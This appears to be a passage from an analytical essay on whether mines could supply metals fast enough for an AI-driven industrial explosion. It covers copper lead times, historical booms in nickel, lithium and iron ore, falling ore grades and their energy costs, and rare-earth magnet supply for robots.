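Other averages range from 16 years to nearly 30, mostly because they cover different mines. S&P Global (2026) gives 16 years for 232 mines of all kinds that were discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025. Its latest exploration review (S&P Global, 2026) gives 17.5 years for copper. International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* reports 24.1 years for 268 mines, with about 10 years in Laos and 34 in Zambia. The often-quoted figure of 29 years for the United States comes from S&P Global (2024) and depends partly on an assumption about projects that haven't opened.

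Lead times also seem to be getting longer. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the average for those that opened in the 1990s. Part of this increase may come from how the sample was chosen. If it includes only mines discovered since 1990, as the 2026 study's sample does, it leaves out any mine that opened in the 1990s after more than ten years of development, which lowers the average for that decade.

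What matters for an industrial explosion is how much of the 17 years consists of work that machines could do faster.

**Exploration.** Geologists drill into a deposit to learn its shape and how much copper the rock contains. S&P Global puts the average depth of copper drilling at about 600 meters, nearly 50% deeper than in 2010. Geologists use the results from one hole to help decide where to drill the next, so they can't drill every hole at once. Robots could still work at many sites at the same time, and AI might need fewer holes to map each deposit.

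The industry could also skip much of this work at first, because it already knows of many deposits it hasn't developed. S&P Global (2025) lists 258 major copper discoveries, of which 162 aren't producing yet. Only 17 of those 162 have reached construction, and 134 don't have a finished feasibility study, the engineering and financial analysis that shows whether a mine would be profitable.

A feasibility study estimates how much ore there is, how to extract it, what that would cost and what the copper would sell for. Most of this is calculation, and AI should be able to do it much faster once the drilling data exist. Environmental studies are harder to speed up, because measuring how a river changes over the seasons takes a year, however many machines collect the samples.

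**Permits and politics.** AI could write an environmental assessment in days, but a government or court still has to accept it. Physical work may account for little of a long delay, as at Cobre Panama, one of the world's largest copper mines. A United Nations survey found the deposit in 1968. After some early development, the project lay dormant until 2003. The Canadian company First Quantum bought the concession in 2012 and began production in 2019, two years after Panama's Supreme Court declared the concession unconstitutional. In 2023, after mass protests, the court struck down a renegotiated agreement and the company shut the mine. In January 2026 it was still closed, despite an investment of $11 billion.

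Much smaller matters than a national protest can also disrupt a mining project. Peru revoked the permit for the Tía María project in April 2026 and restored it 11 days later. Governments could remove many of these delays by changing the law, and some have tried. But local people sometimes oppose mines because they fear for their water or land, and faster machines wouldn't remove those objections.

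**Financing.** Owners often wait until they have investors and a high enough copper price. Enough money could shorten this wait by almost any amount. One objection is that investors would do better elsewhere if capital there could double in a year, since a mine earns nothing until it opens. If a builder spends evenly over 2.3 years, each dollar is tied up for an average of 1.15 years before the mine opens. On the test path, it could have grown 2.2-fold in that time, so the mine in effect costs 2.2 times as much.

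Depletion seems likely to slow growth only slightly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects it to raise the capital intensity of mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc by a factor of two to three over the first several doublings of the economy. In his model, a fivefold increase lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.78 per year, and a twentyfold increase lowers it to 0.75. Copper mining is such a small part of the economy that it can become far more expensive without slowing growth much.

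**Construction.** Mine builders have to remove waste rock, install crushing and processing equipment, and often bring roads, water and power to a remote site. Robots that worked around the clock would speed this up. Binder points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but a mine has to be built where the ore is, and its builders have to dig down to reach the ore.

Expanding an existing mine avoids some of this work, since the roads and power lines are already there. Expansions make up 48% of the new supply in S&P Global's list of projects. But the IEA finds that the capital they need per tonne of output has risen 65% since 2020, to levels typical of new mines.

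### Could mines open fast enough?

Skeptics of an industrial explosion argue that mines open far too slowly to support it. An average copper deposit takes 17 years to go from discovery to first production. On the test path, the economy would grow more than 100,000-fold in that time, so it would need the copper much sooner.

The usual reply is that most of the delay isn't physical work, since construction takes only 2.3 of the 17 years. A fixed construction time also doesn't limit the growth rate. If every mine takes two years to build, the world can still double its output each year by starting twice as many mines each year, as long as builders start early enough and on a large enough scale.

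The reply is right about the long run but doesn't cover the first few years. Even if governments approved every known deposit on the day of full automation, and building took as long as it does now, the first of the newly approved mines would open 2.3 years later. By then the test path would require nearly five times today's output. Until the new mines opened, extra copper could come only from mines already under construction, expansions of existing mines, scrap, and users who could manage with less.

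Diverting copper from other uses would help. Electrical and electronic products and industrial machinery together take about 30% of the copper used in the United States. If the share is similar worldwide, and these are the uses that an industrial explosion needs most, their copper use could double every year for about 21 months before it took everything that mines now produce. That would leave no new copper for house wiring, plumbing or cars, which would be a large sacrifice but is physically possible.

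After 2.3 years, these priority uses would need 34 million tonnes of copper a year, 11 million more than mines supply today. That extra 11 million is about the combined capacity of every project in S&P Global's cost comparison. Over the next year, the same uses would need another 34 million tonnes of yearly capacity, one and a half times what the world's copper mines produce now.

Copper is therefore likely to slow the test path within the first two or three years, well before reserves run out. The delay would be shorter if robots could build a mine in six months, or if companies had finished the studies and permits for many more deposits before full automation arrived. If the doubling time were two years, diverting copper would cover the first three and a half years, longer than it takes to build a mine today.

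## How fast mining has grown, and what automated mines could add

Copper may be a poor guide to how fast mining can grow. Demand for copper has usually risen by only a few percent a year, so copper companies have never had to double their output quickly. Production of some other metals has grown much faster, and those metals give a better idea of what miners can do when buyers want far more metal and will pay for it.

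| Material | Starting year | Output then (tonnes) | Output in 2025 (tonnes) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | 1950 | 251 million | 2.6 billion | 3.2% | 22 |
| Copper | 1950 | 2.4 million | 23 million | 3.1% | 23 |
| Nickel | 1950 | 145,000 | 3.9 million | 4.5% | 16 |
| Aluminum (smelted metal) | 1950 | 1.5 million | about 73 million | 5.3% | 13 |
| Lithium (outside the US) | 1994 | 6,100 | 290,000 | 13% | 5.6 |

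The 2025 figures for iron ore and nickel come from Tuck's *Iron Ore* (2026) and Stewart's *Nickel* (2026). Both lithium figures come from USGS. The 1950 figure for iron ore, from USGS's *Iron Ore Statistics* (2008), could be too high because the agency for many years added China's unprocessed ore to other countries' usable ore. This inflated world totals by 10% to 32%, according to USGS's *Global Iron Ore Production Data*. Even if the 1950 figure is 32% too high, correcting it would shorten the doubling time by only about two years.

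Growth in copper output has slowed. Output doubled in the 12 years after 1900, but at the average pace since 2000, doubling takes 31 years.

Nickel output has more than doubled in a single year on two occasions, rising from 11,800 tonnes to 31,100 in 1923 and from 21,800 to 46,300 in 1933. Both jumps followed a slump, and neither brought output back to its earlier peak, so owners were probably restarting idle mines more than opening new ones.

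World copper output rose only 23% between 1939 and 1943, when wartime governments wanted all the copper they could get. But armies were competing with mines for workers, so we can't tell from this how fast output could grow without a labor shortage.

### Three fast expansions

**Indonesian nickel.** In 2011 Indonesia mined about 14% of the world's 1.94 million tonnes of nickel, according to Earth Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month*, or roughly 270,000 tonnes. In 2014 the Indonesian government banned exports of unprocessed ore to make companies smelt it in the country, and by 2016 output had dropped to around 200,000 tonnes. Meanwhile, Chinese companies built smelters near the mines, with coal-fired power stations to run them. By 2025 Indonesia was mining 2.6 million tonnes, two-thirds of the world total. The doubling time was about two and a half years from the 2016 low, or a little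 over four years from 2011.

Geology helped Indonesia's nickel mining grow, because the ore is in laterites, weathered rock near the surface that miners can dig from open pits. IndexMundi's *Nickel*, a copy of USGS data, shows that world output from laterites rose from 1.67 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.9 million in 2023, an increase that accounts for all the net growth in nickel mining over those years.

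Indonesia's expansion hurt producers elsewhere. Stewart reports that the average price of nickel fell from $25,815 a tonne in 2022 to $15,000 in 2025, and that Australian output fell by more than half in 2025 as companies closed mines. Countries other than Indonesia now mine about a fifth less nickel in total than in 2011, so world output took 14 years to double even though Indonesia's grew almost tenfold.

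**Lithium.** Lithium production grew nearly as fast, and it did so worldwide. Production outside the United States was 29,300 tonnes in 2011 and only 30,800 in 2015, according to IndexMundi's *Salient Lithium Statistics*. Then demand for electric-car batteries rose sharply, and by 2025 output was more than nine times its 2015 level, doubling about every three years. Producers had spare capacity early on. Jaskula (2018) estimates in *Lithium* that their plants could have produced 58,000 tonnes in 2016.

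The lithium industry's small size also helped. It still produces only about an eightieth as many tonnes as copper mining, and just 38 operations supply most of the world's lithium, according to *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026). A few new mines can therefore make a big difference. Two that opened in Mali in 2024 raised the country's output from 770 tonnes that year to 9,400 the next.

Lithium also shows how fast miners respond to a severe shortage. The price of battery-grade lithium carbonate in China rose from $8,150 a tonne in December 2020 to about $67,000 two years later. The USGS estimated that world output grew 29% in 2021 and, a year later, that it grew 38% in 2022. An eightfold increase in price thus produced at most 38% growth in a year. High prices also paid for projects that opened later, but output took three more years to double from its 2022 level. The average price fell 86% between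 2022 and 2025, and some producers postponed expansions.

**Australian iron ore.** Australia's output rose from roughly 170 million tonnes in 2000 to a little over 800 million in 2015, as China built cities and factories. On average, output doubled in just under seven years. Companies already knew of huge, rich deposits near the surface in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, and most of the ore needed little processing beyond crushing and screening, so the main job was to open pits and build railways and ports.

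The mining company Fortescue spent about $9 billion to add 100 million tonnes of yearly capacity. At that price, doubling the world's iron ore output would cost around $240 billion, which is less than 1% of what the world invests in a year. Poorer or more remote deposits would cost more to develop, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for iron.

World iron ore output grew more slowly than Australia's, taking about 15 years to double. It was 1.25 billion tonnes in 2004, and *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2024) gives 2.45 billion for 2019. Prices had begun to fall rapidly by 2014 (Tuck, 2017, *Iron Ore*). Australian output was flat in 2025.

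In all three booms, supply eventually exceeded demand. For much of the time, miners therefore had no reason to expand production faster, so past growth rates don't show how fast they could have expanded it.

### What today's automated mines achieve

Mining companies already automate a good deal of their work. At large iron ore mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks carry ore out of the pits, automated drills bore holes for explosives, and driverless trains take the ore to port. Staff supervise much of this from Perth, more than a thousand kilometers away. Some mines use sensors to scan broken rock on conveyor belts so machines can discard pieces with little metal. Exploration companies train models on geological surveys to help decide where to drill.

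The mining company Rio Tinto reported in 2017 that each of its driverless trucks had worked about 700 hours more in a year than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Fortescue has claimed a 30% gain in productivity from its driverless trucks. These are the companies' own figures, and both had reasons to present automation as a success. Better trucks also don't produce more metal if the plant that processes the ore is already running at capacity, because the extra ore piles up outside it.

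Startups such as Mariana Minerals promise more. Mariana plans to run a copper mine and refinery in Utah with very few people, using software that its chief executive, Caldwell, describes in detail in *Copper One*. But the company had not restarted mining when he wrote, so there are no results to judge. It aims to produce 50,000 tonnes of copper a year, partly from scrap, and matching today's world mine output would take 460 sites of that size. Caldwell's evidence that automation works is the Garpenberg mine in Sweden, which introduced automation and remote control over 13 years.

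Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* may overestimate how much automation could increase output from existing mines. To estimate what industries could produce by running around the clock, he uses 46 hours a week for mining. Going from 46 hours to all 168 would raise output 3.7-fold. But the 46-hour figure comes from employment statistics, so it measures how long a miner works rather than how long a mine runs. Many large mines already run day and night by using several crews.

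A more helpful figure from Binder is that US mining, including oil and gas, runs at about 85% of capacity, so running at full capacity would add 18% to output. If every metal mine in the world made the same gain, and automation then raised output by another 30%, total output would rise by about 53%. Growth on the test path would use up that increase in a little over seven months. This estimate is generous because it applies Fortescue's gain from trucks to the whole mine.

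### What automation changes and what it doesn't

Automation mainly saves labor, and large mines use little labor for what they produce. In 2025 about 4,300 people worked at American iron ore mines and processing plants, which produced ore worth $3.38 billion, or nearly $800,000 per worker, according to Tuck. If each worker costs $150,000 a year, replacing all of them would save about a fifth of the ore's value.

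The savings could be larger at remote sites, where companies must fly in, house and feed workers. Some deposits that are too isolated to be profitable now might become worth mining. Machines could also work in deep, hot tunnels where people can't stay for long, and a shortage of engineers or drivers would no longer delay projects.

But a mine without people still has to move the same amount of rock. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper, so a tonne of metal takes at least 200 tonnes of ore, plus whatever waste rock lies on top. Doubling copper output would require another 4.6 billion tonnes of ore a year, far more than all the iron ore mined today. Driverless trucks that work longer hours would reduce the number of new trucks needed, but the crushers and mills, and the power and water to run them, would still have to roughly double.

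Waste disposal might be the hardest part of mining to speed up. Most copper mines grind their ore and separate out a concentrate that is about 30% copper. This leaves around 98% of the ore as tailings, a wet sludge that companies usually store behind dams. If a company raises a dam too quickly, the sludge doesn't have time to drain, and the trapped water can make the dam collapse. Robots could build more dams without making the sludge drain any faster. Companies can press the water out with filters instead, although this takes more equipment and energy.

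In an industrial explosion, robots would also build the trucks, mills and power stations. This would matter more than anything today's automated mines do, because it could shorten the time needed to open a new mine. The gains reported so far provide little evidence of how much time this could save, because they come from operating mines that human crews built.

### How unusual would a yearly doubling be?

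The table compares the fastest expansions with growth on the test path over the same number of years.

| Expansion | Actual growth | Doubling time (years) | Growth on the test path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian nickel, 2016–2025 | 13-fold | 2.4 | 512-fold |
| Lithium outside the US, 2015–2025 | 9-fold | 3.1 | 1,024-fold |
| Australian iron ore, 2000–2015 | nearly 5-fold | 6.7 | 32,768-fold |
| World copper, 1900–1912 | 2-fold | 12 | 4,096-fold |

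A yearly doubling is more than twice as fast as the best of these, Indonesian nickel, and that case makes rapid growth look easier than it is. Indonesian production started from a low point after the export ban and grew partly by taking sales from mines in other countries. On the test path, the whole world would have to expand output of every major metal at once, so producers would have no competitors to displace. World copper output has never doubled in less than about ten years, except in recoveries from slumps.

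A two-year doubling time is closer to growth rates that mining has already reached. Indonesian nickel output grew almost that fast for nine years, and lithium output came close in 2022. For the major metals, though, it would still be far faster than past growth. World copper output would have to rise by 23 million tonnes in two years, but it has risen by only about 10 million since 2000.

The lithium boom shows that high prices alone don't produce a yearly doubling, even in a small industry with spare capacity and known deposits. But these booms don't prove that automated mining would be too slow, because human crews did nearly all the building, and lithium prices were high for only about two years, too short a time to plan and build many new mines.

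Output from a single project can rise quickly once the mine, railway and port are ready. The Simandou project in Guinea began commercial production of iron ore in late 2025, and Mining Technology, a trade publication, expects Guinea's output to jump from 2.9 million tonnes that year to 35.4 million in 2026. Doubling world iron ore output in a year would take about 80 expansions of that size, and doubling it again the next year would take about 160 more.

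## Falling ore grades and the energy cost of metal

Opening enough mines would be harder still if the new ones had poorer ore. Ore grade is the share of an ore's mass that is the metal being mined. When the grade halves, a mine has to dig up and process twice as much ore for each tonne of metal, which takes more fuel, electricity and machinery. Copper is useful for studying this effect because its average grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and many companies publish the energy use of their copper mines.

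### From rock to metal

Miners drill and blast the rock, then haul it out of the pit. Crushers break up the ore, and mills grind it finely enough to separate grains of copper mineral from the rock around them. The powder then goes into flotation tanks, where chemicals in the water make the copper mineral grains cling to air bubbles. The bubbles rise to form a froth, which machines skim off and dry into a concentrate of about 30% copper. Smelters melt the concentrate and use oxygen to remove sulfur and other impurities. Electrolysis then purifies the copper to 99.99%.

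Every step up to flotation handles the full mass of the ore, but a smelter handles only concentrate, which has the same copper content whether the original ore was rich or poor. *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs* (Koppelaar and Koppelaar, 2016) reproduces figures that Marsden calculated in 2008 from eight mines owned by Freeport-McMoRan. The figures are in gigajoules (billions of joules) per tonne of copper, and the grinding figures here are the midpoints of his ranges.

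| Step | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Grinding | 8.5 | 16.5 | 33.1 |
| Flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Smelting | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Electrolytic refining | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Total | 35 | 53 | 89 |

Going from 1% ore to 0.25% ore quadruples the energy used up to the end of flotation but multiplies the total by only 2.6. Smelting and refining account for half of the total energy for the richest ore in the table and less than a fifth for the poorest.

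The quadrupling follows from simple arithmetic. If G is the ore grade and R is the share of the copper that the plants recover, then

tonnes of ore per tonne of copper = 1 / (G × R)

At 90% recovery, producing a tonne of copper takes 222 tonnes of ore at a grade of 0.5% and 444 tonnes at 0.25%. Open pits also produce waste rock, sometimes ten tonnes or more for each tonne of ore. With two tonnes of waste per tonne of ore, a mine with 0.5% ore moves 667 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper.

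If every tonne of ore takes the same energy to process, the energy per tonne of copper is

E = a + b/G

where a is the energy for smelting and refining, and b/G is the energy for everything before that. Marsden's figures fit this formula closely, with a at about 17 gigajoules and b at about 18 when G is in percent.

### How much energy does poorer ore take?

Researchers often approximate the energy needed per tonne of metal as proportional to 1/Gⁿ, where G is the ore grade and n is a constant. If n is 1, halving the grade doubles the energy.

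Fizaine and Court (2015), in *Renewable electricity producing technologies and metal depletion*, estimated that the energy needed to produce a tonne of metal from ore is inversely proportional to the ore's grade raised to the power 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.78). Halving the grade would then raise energy use by about 52%. But they compared 34 different metals, so the exponent also reflects differences in chemistry. Aluminum, for example, takes about 212 gigajoules per tonne, several times as much as copper, even though its ore is far richer. They also plot a curve for copper alone, based on earlier work, with an exponent of 0.86. On that curve, halving the grade raises energy use by about 81%.

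Marsden's figures suggest that no single exponent fits all ore grades. Halving the grade from 1% to 0.5% raises his total energy figure by 53%, and halving it again raises it by 68%. As the ore gets poorer, smelting makes up a smaller share of the total and the exponent approaches 1.

For mining and milling alone, the exponent could be higher than 1, because poorer ore often contains smaller grains of copper mineral and mills have to grind it more finely to free them. In one analysis that Koppelaar and Koppelaar cite, grinding to 5 micrometers instead of 75 nearly doubled the energy needed per tonne of copper, including the energy used to make supplies such as the steel balls in the mills.

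Koppelaar and Koppelaar tested this on 191 yearly figures from 28 copper operations. For mines that use flotation, the best fit was a curve even steeper than a power law, in which the logarithm of energy use rises with 1/G and with the depth of the mine. At a depth of 300 meters, it gives these figures for producing concentrate:

| Ore grade | Surface mine (gigajoules per tonne) | Underground mine (gigajoules per tonne) |
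|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52 | 60 |
| 0.4% | 95 | 127 |
| 0.3% | 255 | 447 |

Koppelaar and Koppelaar also fitted ordinary power laws in *Ore grade and depth impacts on copper energy inputs*, the supplement to their paper. The exponents are roughly 1.8 for surface mines and 2.9 for underground ones, but these curves predicted energy use less accurately than using the average for every mine would have.

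The figures for 0.3% ore are probably much too high. No mine in the sample used more than about 105 gigajoules per tonne, so the formula extrapolates far beyond the data. The 191 figures also include many years from the same few mines, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Highland Valley Copper, a large Canadian mine, processed ore with a grade of 0.30% in 2012, according to the International Copper Association. The mine seems unlikely to have used five times as much energy per tonne as a mine with 0.5% ore.

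Koppelaar and Koppelaar found no significant effect of grade for mines that dissolve copper out of the ore with acid. These mines skip fine grinding, so a weaker effect is plausible, but they still have to dig up more rock as the grade falls.

An exponent of about 1 therefore seems reasonable for mining and milling, with some risk that it is too low for very poor ore.

### What happened at Chile's copper mines

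*Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* (Calvo, Mudd and colleagues, 2016) found that the average grade at a group of copper mines fell by about 25% in ten years, while production rose by 30% and total energy use rose by 46%. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says the mines were in Chile and the period was 2003 to 2013. He quotes the increase in energy use but does not mention the increase in production.

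Energy use per tonne of copper rose by only about 12% (1.46/1.30). If it had varied as 1/G, a 25% fall in grade would have raised it by 33%. To produce 30% more copper from the lower-grade ore, the mines would have had to process about 73% more ore, so energy use per tonne of ore fell by around 16%.

This assumes that "production" in the study's summary means copper. If it means ore, copper output fell slightly and energy use per tonne of copper rose by about half, which would suggest an exponent above 1. Copper is the more natural reading, but the ambiguity makes the figures weak evidence for any particular exponent.

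Falling grades caused only part of the increase. Pits get deeper as they age, so trucks carry ore farther uphill. The consultancy AME Group also points to harder ore and the growing use of seawater, which takes energy to desalinate and pump to the mines.

Companies commonly process their richest ore first to recover their investment sooner, so grades at existing mines can fall even if the world is not running out of good ore. At Highland Valley, the grade fell from 0.47% in 1988 to 0.30% in 2012. A study that follows the same mines for ten years will record this kind of decline even if new mines elsewhere have better ore.

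### Has technology kept up?

Over the twentieth century, technology more than made up for poorer ore. Average copper grades fell from about 2% to 0.8%, while the inflation-adjusted US copper price fell from $8,000 a tonne at the start of the century to about $2,350 in 1999. Flotation, larger mines and the use of acid to recover copper from old waste all helped. Energy use in smelting fell by a factor of 30 after 1900. But Koppelaar and Koppelaar caution that many things affect the price, which roughly quadrupled between the end of the century and 2011.

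Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, modeled the energy needed to produce copper with the methods typical of the 1930s, 1970s and 2010s. They conclude that better technology has so far offset falling grades, though they think further improvements will be vital if deposits get worse. Their model leaves out the energy needed to build mines and equipment, so it can't show whether technology has also held down the amount of machinery needed per tonne.

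The largest of these savings would be hard to repeat. Most of the improvement in smelting came before 1950, and smelting now takes only about a fifth of the energy needed to get copper from 0.5% ore, so future savings would have to come mainly from digging and grinding. Digging can still improve. Between 2000 and 2005, for example, a better drilling machine raised the possible drilling rate in underground mines from 275 to 450 meters an hour.

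Technology would also have to improve much faster. Copper ore grades took a century to fall from 2% to 0.8%, so the ore needed per tonne of copper grew by about 0.9% a year. If copper mining doubled every year, the grade might halve in under seven years, and the ore needed per tonne would then grow by more than 10% a year.

### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the cost of scarce metals would not keep rising smoothly as grades fell. Some of the copper in the Earth's crust is in separate grains of copper minerals, in rock with a grade of roughly 0.1% or more. The rest is scattered through ordinary rock as single atoms, each replacing another atom in a crystal. Skinner thought very little rock had a grade in between. He called this gap the mineralogical barrier, and for copper it should lie near 0.1%.

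Mills can separate grains of copper mineral from rock, but grinding can't free single copper atoms from a crystal. To extract those atoms, processors would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nickel, zinc, lead, tin and cobalt should have similar barriers. Iron and aluminum are common enough that their grades should decline smoothly.

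The chemical part of this argument is fairly secure, because flotation works only on separate mineral grains. The claimed scarcity of rock with intermediate grades is less certain, because companies mostly test rock where they expect to find ore. Mining data don't settle the question, because the lowest grade in Koppelaar and Koppelaar's sample is 0.22%, about twice the supposed barrier. The hundredfold jump is an estimate, because no working copper mine extracts metal from ordinary rock.

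Conventional milling and flotation become impractical below about 0.2%, so miners may reach that limit before the barrier. If Skinner was wrong, and rock just below 0.1% held as much copper as all known and undiscovered deposits together, the extra copper would meet demand on the test path for about one more year.

### How much would poorer ore slow growth?

Binder estimates how much more capital copper mining would need as the economy grew. He assumes that copper in use grows in proportion to the economy and that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Doubling the economy would therefore require another 800 million tonnes of copper. His multipliers match a 1/G rule, where G is the ore grade, starting from 0.5% ore.

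| Size of economy | Extra copper needed (billion tonnes) | Grade of poorest ore mined | Capital per tonne | Years to mine it, test path | Years to mine it, two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 times | 3.2 | 0.25% | 2.0 times | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 7.8 | 13.5 |

The last two columns show how long mines would take to produce the extra copper if their output grew at the same rate as the economy. On the test path, mines would have produced only about 300 million tonnes by the time the economy is ten times today's size. A shortage of mines would therefore slow growth years before poor ore became a serious problem.

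Nickel has slightly higher multipliers than copper, reaching 4.0 in an economy ten times today's size. Iron and aluminum reach only 1.4. Binder finds that poorer ore of all kinds would lower his estimate of the growth rate over the economy's first several doublings by about 0.02 per year, from 0.79 to 0.77. This adds about eight days to the doubling time. It may overstate the loss, because his table suggests a figure closer to 0.01 for the metals alone, and manufacturers could switch to cheaper materials.

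The effect of falling ore grades is small because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment and buildings. Fizaine and Court estimate that producing metals takes about 10% of the world's primary energy, most of it for steel. Copper takes only 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's primary energy.

The multipliers are uncertain for several reasons. They come from an appendix that Binder says was written "with heavy AI assistance", and they use evidence about energy use to estimate equipment costs, which may not rise at the same rate. His capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so the model gives copper mining the same capital intensity as the other mining in its group. The data also describe the average existing mine, but growth depends on the cost of the next one. The tenfold case would need 7.2 billion tonnes of extra copper, more than the roughly 5 billion that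 geologists think remains in deposits, and Binder doubts that the calculation holds that far.

These problems probably don't change the result much for the fivefold case. If Koppelaar and Koppelaar's steep formula applied to capital as well as energy, 0.25% ore would need about 11 times as much capital. In Binder's model, growth is still 0.77 per year when copper, nickel, lead and zinc need ten times as much capital.

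Even at a small share of total cost, the mines could still be hard to build. If copper output doubled every year for 6.6 years, mines would then be producing about 97 times as much copper as today, from ore half as rich. If they recovered 90% of the copper in the ore, they would have to dig up nearly a trillion tonnes of ore a year, close to 200 times the present amount, and dispose of almost all of it after removing the copper.

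## Rare-earth magnets for robots, and minor metals for chips

Robots and computers also need metals that the world produces in far smaller amounts than iron or copper. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* values the market for the 17 rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals, at only about $6.4 billion. A few new projects can expand a small market quickly, as the lithium boom showed. But a small market also depends on a few plants, and most of the rare-earth plants are in China.

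### Why robot joints use rare-earth magnets

An electric motor turns because the magnetic field of its fixed part, the stator, pushes against the field of its rotating part, the rotor. In a typical robot joint, current in copper windings produces the stator's field, while permanent magnets supply the rotor's field without any current. The torque, or turning force, is roughly

T = k × B × A × V

where B is the strength of the magnets' field in the gap between rotor and stator, A is the current per meter around the stator, V is the rotor's volume and k is a constant. More current means more heat, which limits A. A stronger magnet therefore allows a smaller motor.

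Neodymium-iron-boron magnets are among the strongest that manufacturers can buy, so motors made with them can be lighter. Weight matters more in a robot than in a factory pump, because a robot has to carry its own motors. A heavier motor at the wrist gives the elbow and shoulder more to lift, so their motors have to be heavier too. Efficiency also matters, because a humanoid robot runs on a battery. The one in Tesla's Optimus lasts about eight hours of mixed work, according to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*. The IEA estimates that motors with rare-earth magnets use 20–40% less energy than ordinary ones.

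Heat is the main weakness of these magnets. When a magnet is hot, the field from the motor's windings can more easily reverse the magnetization of some of its grains, and the damage remains after the magnet cools. Joint motors can get hot even when they barely move, because holding up a heavy load takes a steady current. Replacing a little of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, raises the magnet's coercivity (its resistance to demagnetization). Magnets with these additions can withstand up to 230°C. But dysprosium and terbium are expensive and weaken the magnet slightly, so manufacturers use as little of them as they can.

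### How many robots could today's magnet output supply?

Adamas Intelligence, a research company, expects an advanced humanoid robot to contain about 4 kg of rare-earth magnets, according to *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*. Argus Media reports industry estimates of 3.5–4 kg. Future robots may need more, because Adamas expects the average number of motors in a humanoid to rise from about 36 to nearly 78, roughly its count of the joints in a human body.

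World magnet output is less certain. Adamas Intelligence calculated that ten billion robots would use 186 years of production, which implies about 215,000 tonnes a year if each robot contains 4 kg of magnets. A market report sold by GII Korea puts demand at 385,000 tonnes in 2025. The IEA's figures suggest a total in between. They imply that the world used about 90,000 tonnes of the four magnet elements (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) in 2024, enough for at most 300,000 tonnes of magnets, since rare earths make up roughly 30% of a magnet's weight.

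The table uses 215,000 and 385,000 tonnes as the range and assumes that every magnet goes into a robot.

| Robots | Magnets needed (tonnes) | Years at present output | Years on test path | Years with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40,000 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 100 million | 400,000 | 1.0–1.9 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.9–1.4 |
| 1 billion | 4 million | 10–19 | 3.0–3.8 | 4.4–5.8 |

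A robot running nearly around the clock works more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so a billion robots could work more hours than all the people now employed in the world.

Growth might require more robots a year than this. In the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot-making accounts for 1.4% of output. World gross output, which includes sales between companies, is very roughly $200 trillion a year. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 1.4% of that would buy about 93 million robots a year, which would need about 370,000 tonnes of magnets. That is close to the highest estimate of current world production for all uses, and on the test path the requirement would double every year.

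Magnet production has never grown nearly that fast. Demand for the four magnet elements took about a decade to double after 2015, and robots have so far contributed almost nothing to that demand. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* reports a forecast of 890,000 humanoids in 2030, which would use about 3,200 tonnes of magnets.

If robots kept their present design, magnets could therefore limit robot production within the first year or two. The limit might come later, because Binder expects the economy to take several years to shift toward its fastest-growing mix. He also thinks specialized machines would do much of the work more efficiently than humanoids.

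### The balance problem

Rare earths occur together in the same minerals, in proportions that vary by deposit and that miners can't change. Anyone who mines neodymium also gets cerium and lanthanum, which glass polishers and catalyst makers use. These two make up almost half of all rare earths by weight. If magnet production grew tenfold from the same ores while other uses stayed the same, miners would have no buyers for about nine-tenths of their cerium and lanthanum.

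The IEA warns that this surplus can make a mine unprofitable, but judging by its own figures, the loss would usually be small. The four magnet elements account for 96% of the market's value, so miners would lose about 4% of their revenue on average if nobody bought the other elements. They would still have to store the unwanted material, and some ores also contain radioactive thorium and uranium.

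Dysprosium supply is harder to increase. If dysprosium makes up 1% of the rare earths in an ore, each extra tonne comes with 99 tonnes of the others, which may include far more neodymium than magnet makers want. Unless the dysprosium price rises enough to pay for most of the mining, miners have little reason to expand.

Miners can improve the ratio by choosing a different ore. Most large hard-rock mines extract bastnaesite or monazite, which contain mainly the lighter elements such as neodymium. Some clays contain much more dysprosium and terbium. The rare earths in these clays are loosely attached to the surface of the particles, so miners can wash them out with a salt solution without crushing or grinding. This should make clay mines quicker and cheaper to build. But miners often pump the solution straight into the ground, where it can pollute soil and groundwater, and the IEA is less sure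 that clay mining can expand on a large scale.

Much of the current supply is also easily disrupted. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, mostly at informal sites in Kachin State, and sent the material to China for processing. Local disputes closed the border at the end of that year, and it reopened only gradually in 2025.

Manufacturers can protect a magnet from demagnetization with much less dysprosium or terbium, both scarce metals, than they would need if they mixed the metal in throughout. Demagnetization tends to start at the surface of a magnet's grains, so they can coat a finished magnet with either metal and heat it until the metal seeps in along the boundaries between grains.

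### Plenty of ore, but few refineries

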